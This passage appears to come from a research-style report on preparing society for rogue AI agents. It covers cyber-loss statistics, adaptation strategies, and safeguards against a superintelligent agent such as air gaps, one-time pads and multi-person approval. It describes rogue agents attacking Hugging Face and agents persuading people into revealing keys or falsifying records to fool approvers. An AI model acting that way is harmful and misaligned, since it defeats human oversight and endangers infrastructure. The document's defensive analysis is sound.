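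Stopping more attacks reduces the largest loss to expect. With an exponent of 0.7, containing 9,000 of the 10,000 cases would lower the median largest loss from $8.7 billion to about $330 million, although any of the remaining 1,000 could still cause a much larger loss. If limits on agents' access instead capped every loss at $1 million, the cap would affect only about 4% of the cases but would hold the total for all 10,000 to about $1.1 billion.

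### How heavy is the tail of cyber losses?

Most published estimates for cyber losses give an exponent below 1. Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008) counted how many people's personal information was lost in each data breach and found an exponent of 0.7, plus or minus 0.1, across organizations of different types and sizes. Chen and Wang cite later studies that put the exponent for financial losses from cyber incidents between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly had no finite average, whatever the industry, and warned that this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

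Losses from real incidents show the same imbalance. In publicly reported incidents from 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 but the average was $14 million, according to the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025). The institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) covered the 103 largest events of 2015 to 2019, which cost $18 billion in total. NotPetya accounted for nearly a fifth of that, or less than $3.6 billion, but the White House estimated that it cost $10 billion. Reported losses may therefore leave out much of the damage from the largest events.

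The most recent study is also the most relevant to attacks that spread. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organizations. They used the number of victims as a proxy for the size of the loss because insurance claims do not record the full economic cost. Their tail exponent was 0.74, which means that events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare.

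The largest event in Henderson and colleagues' data was a mass data theft through the file-transfer program MOVEit. They then estimated that an event 100 times as large, which might cost $200 billion, would happen once every 206 years on average. The standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years, so the estimate is close to a guess. Two distributions with thinner tails fitted the data slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. People may also limit the largest events by reacting to them, as companies did when they switched off their computers after hearing about NotPetya.

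Henderson and colleagues find their result reassuring because the insurance market survived two natural disasters in the last 20 years that cost more than $200 billion each. This is a fair point about insurance, but the result is less reassuring about rogue agents because the insurance claims come from a period when people directed the attacks and agents could do little on their own. Faster attacks might make large losses more common and would leave people less time to switch anything off.

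Researchers can't yet answer this question from databases of rogue-agent incidents, because the databases mostly omit the size of the loss. Even with good data, researchers could estimate how quickly losses become rarer with size only within the range of sizes they had observed.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

Governments and companies could also try to lower q. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting AI models will become harder as training them gets cheaper and more organizations can do it. It recommends adaptation, meaning reducing the harm from a given AI capability without changing who has it.

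"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy, according to when each takes effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less appealing to attempt, defense prevents an attempt from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the harm that follows. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance might mean international agreements to prosecute attackers, and defense might mean using AI to find and fix software flaws. Remedy could include backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid.

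Avoidance and defense have to be more reliable when the harm cannot be repaired. Suppose avoidance stops 90% of attempts, defense stops 99% of the rest, and remedy repairs 99% of the harm that still occurs. If these work independently, one attempt in 100,000 causes lasting damage. If the harm cannot be repaired, one in 1,000 does. With 10,000 attempts a year, lasting damage would occur on average once every ten years in the first case and ten times a year in the second.

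Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that society may adapt too slowly to prevent irreversible damage. They point out that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after people widely understood them. In their example of losing control of AI, institutions gradually hand over more decisions to it. Their proposals for that case, such as audits and whistleblower protection, would do less against an agent that goes rogue in the middle of a task.

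### Preparing before a capability spreads

Society needs time to adapt its defenses. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that a new capability usually appears first in an expensive model that few people can use, and that the cost of matching that model then falls quickly, often within a couple of years. She calls the period in between an "adaptation buffer", in which society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparation might include helping utilities rework their security and stockpiling protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

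The buffer protects much less against rogue agents than against criminals, because the newest models can go rogue before anyone else has them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so Hugging Face had no buffer. Toner says that the argument does not cover loss of control, and that even for misuse the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. The buffer should still help against rogue agents that run on older or open-weight models, if defenders use the time. Many servers will probably never get the PHP2Shell repair, however much time their owners have.

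*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a more modest case for early work, treating the effort to manage the hacking abilities of models like Claude Mythos as practice for the stronger models that will follow.

### Defenses against a superintelligent agent

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND propose that some safeguards could work against an agent far more capable than people, because it would still have to obey mathematics and physics. Their example is a secret message between two people. The defenders can move the encryption keys to an offline device and block radio signals with a metal enclosure. Finally, they can encrypt the message with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. More computing power does not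 help an attacker break this encryption.

An agent could still trick or persuade someone into revealing the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion isn't certain to work and risks exposing the agent, and that defenders can require several people to approve an important action. They hope to slow an attacker down, force it to use more resources and make detection more likely, but they don't promise perfect protection.

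This is a hypothesis, and the history of such safeguards gives reasons to doubt it. Human attackers got the Stuxnet worm into Iranian nuclear facilities whose computers had no internet connection. Engineers can protect a single message very well, but the world's weapons, power stations and water systems have far more weak points, and people would have to keep checking all of them as AI improved. An agent that invented a new kind of weapon might also bypass the protected systems.

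Hardening is still worth attempting. A safeguard on a water system works the same way whether the attacker is a rogue agent, a criminal or a hostile government, and it doesn't depend on any AI developer's honesty or skill. It would also help against agents as good as human experts, even if it failed against a superintelligence.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes preparing for the harm that responding to a rogue agent would cause. Defenders may need to stop the agent by shutting down a network or data center, and people could die if hospitals or water supplies depend on it. A hospital that can work on paper for two days can disconnect at the first sign of trouble, while one that can't may wait for proof before disconnecting. Preparing for a shutdown therefore reduces losses and helps defenders contain the agent quickly.

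### Money and programs

Funding for this work has grown in 2026, and much of it comes from OpenAI and its foundation. The OpenAI Foundation is finalizing more than $130 million in grants through its AI Resilience program, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and life sciences in the years ahead, but has not said how much will go to resilience.

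OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the company's $1 billion commitment of September 2026, which includes training, technical help and subsidized access to OpenAI's own cybersecurity models. The cost to the company may therefore be well under $1 billion. American operators of essential services will benefit first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The program could help small utilities that can't afford good security, though it would also lead many of them to rely on the same models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company began giving approved biodefense developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-science model, in May.

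Governments have less to guide their spending than these calculations might suggest. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments lack a common framework for analyzing such incidents, and that experts do not agree on which capabilities could lead to one. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is and how well it can cope with a shock and adapt. These would help a government find gaps, but because they measure preparation, a country could score well on them and still have a high q.

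### Which measures work against permanent harm?

The proposals differ most in what they can do about harm that nobody can repair.

| Measure | Effect on recoverable losses | Effect on permanent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access, physical separation, approval by several people | Lowers q | Lowers q |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Lowers q | Lowers q if the agent has to break in |
| Faster detection and shutdown | Lowers q | Lowers q if the harm takes many steps |
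| Screening DNA orders | Little | Lowers q for engineered pathogens |
| Vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air | Little | Reduces the number of deaths |
| Backups, spare capacity and repair plans | Reduces the loss | Prevents some indirect deaths |
| Compensation | Shares the cost | Doesn't undo it |

Only the measures in the first row lower q for almost every kind of harm, because they work before the agent acts and don't depend on what it is trying to do. But an agent with fewer permissions can do less useful work. Software repair comes next, but it does nothing about an agent that already has legitimate access. Backups and compensation are worth paying for because most losses are recoverable, but they should not count toward the reliability that the worst cases require.

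Strict limits are most practical for a few very dangerous actions, such as using a pathogen in a laboratory. If several people have to approve each use, at least one should check the request against information the agent can't change, in case the others rely on a falsified record.
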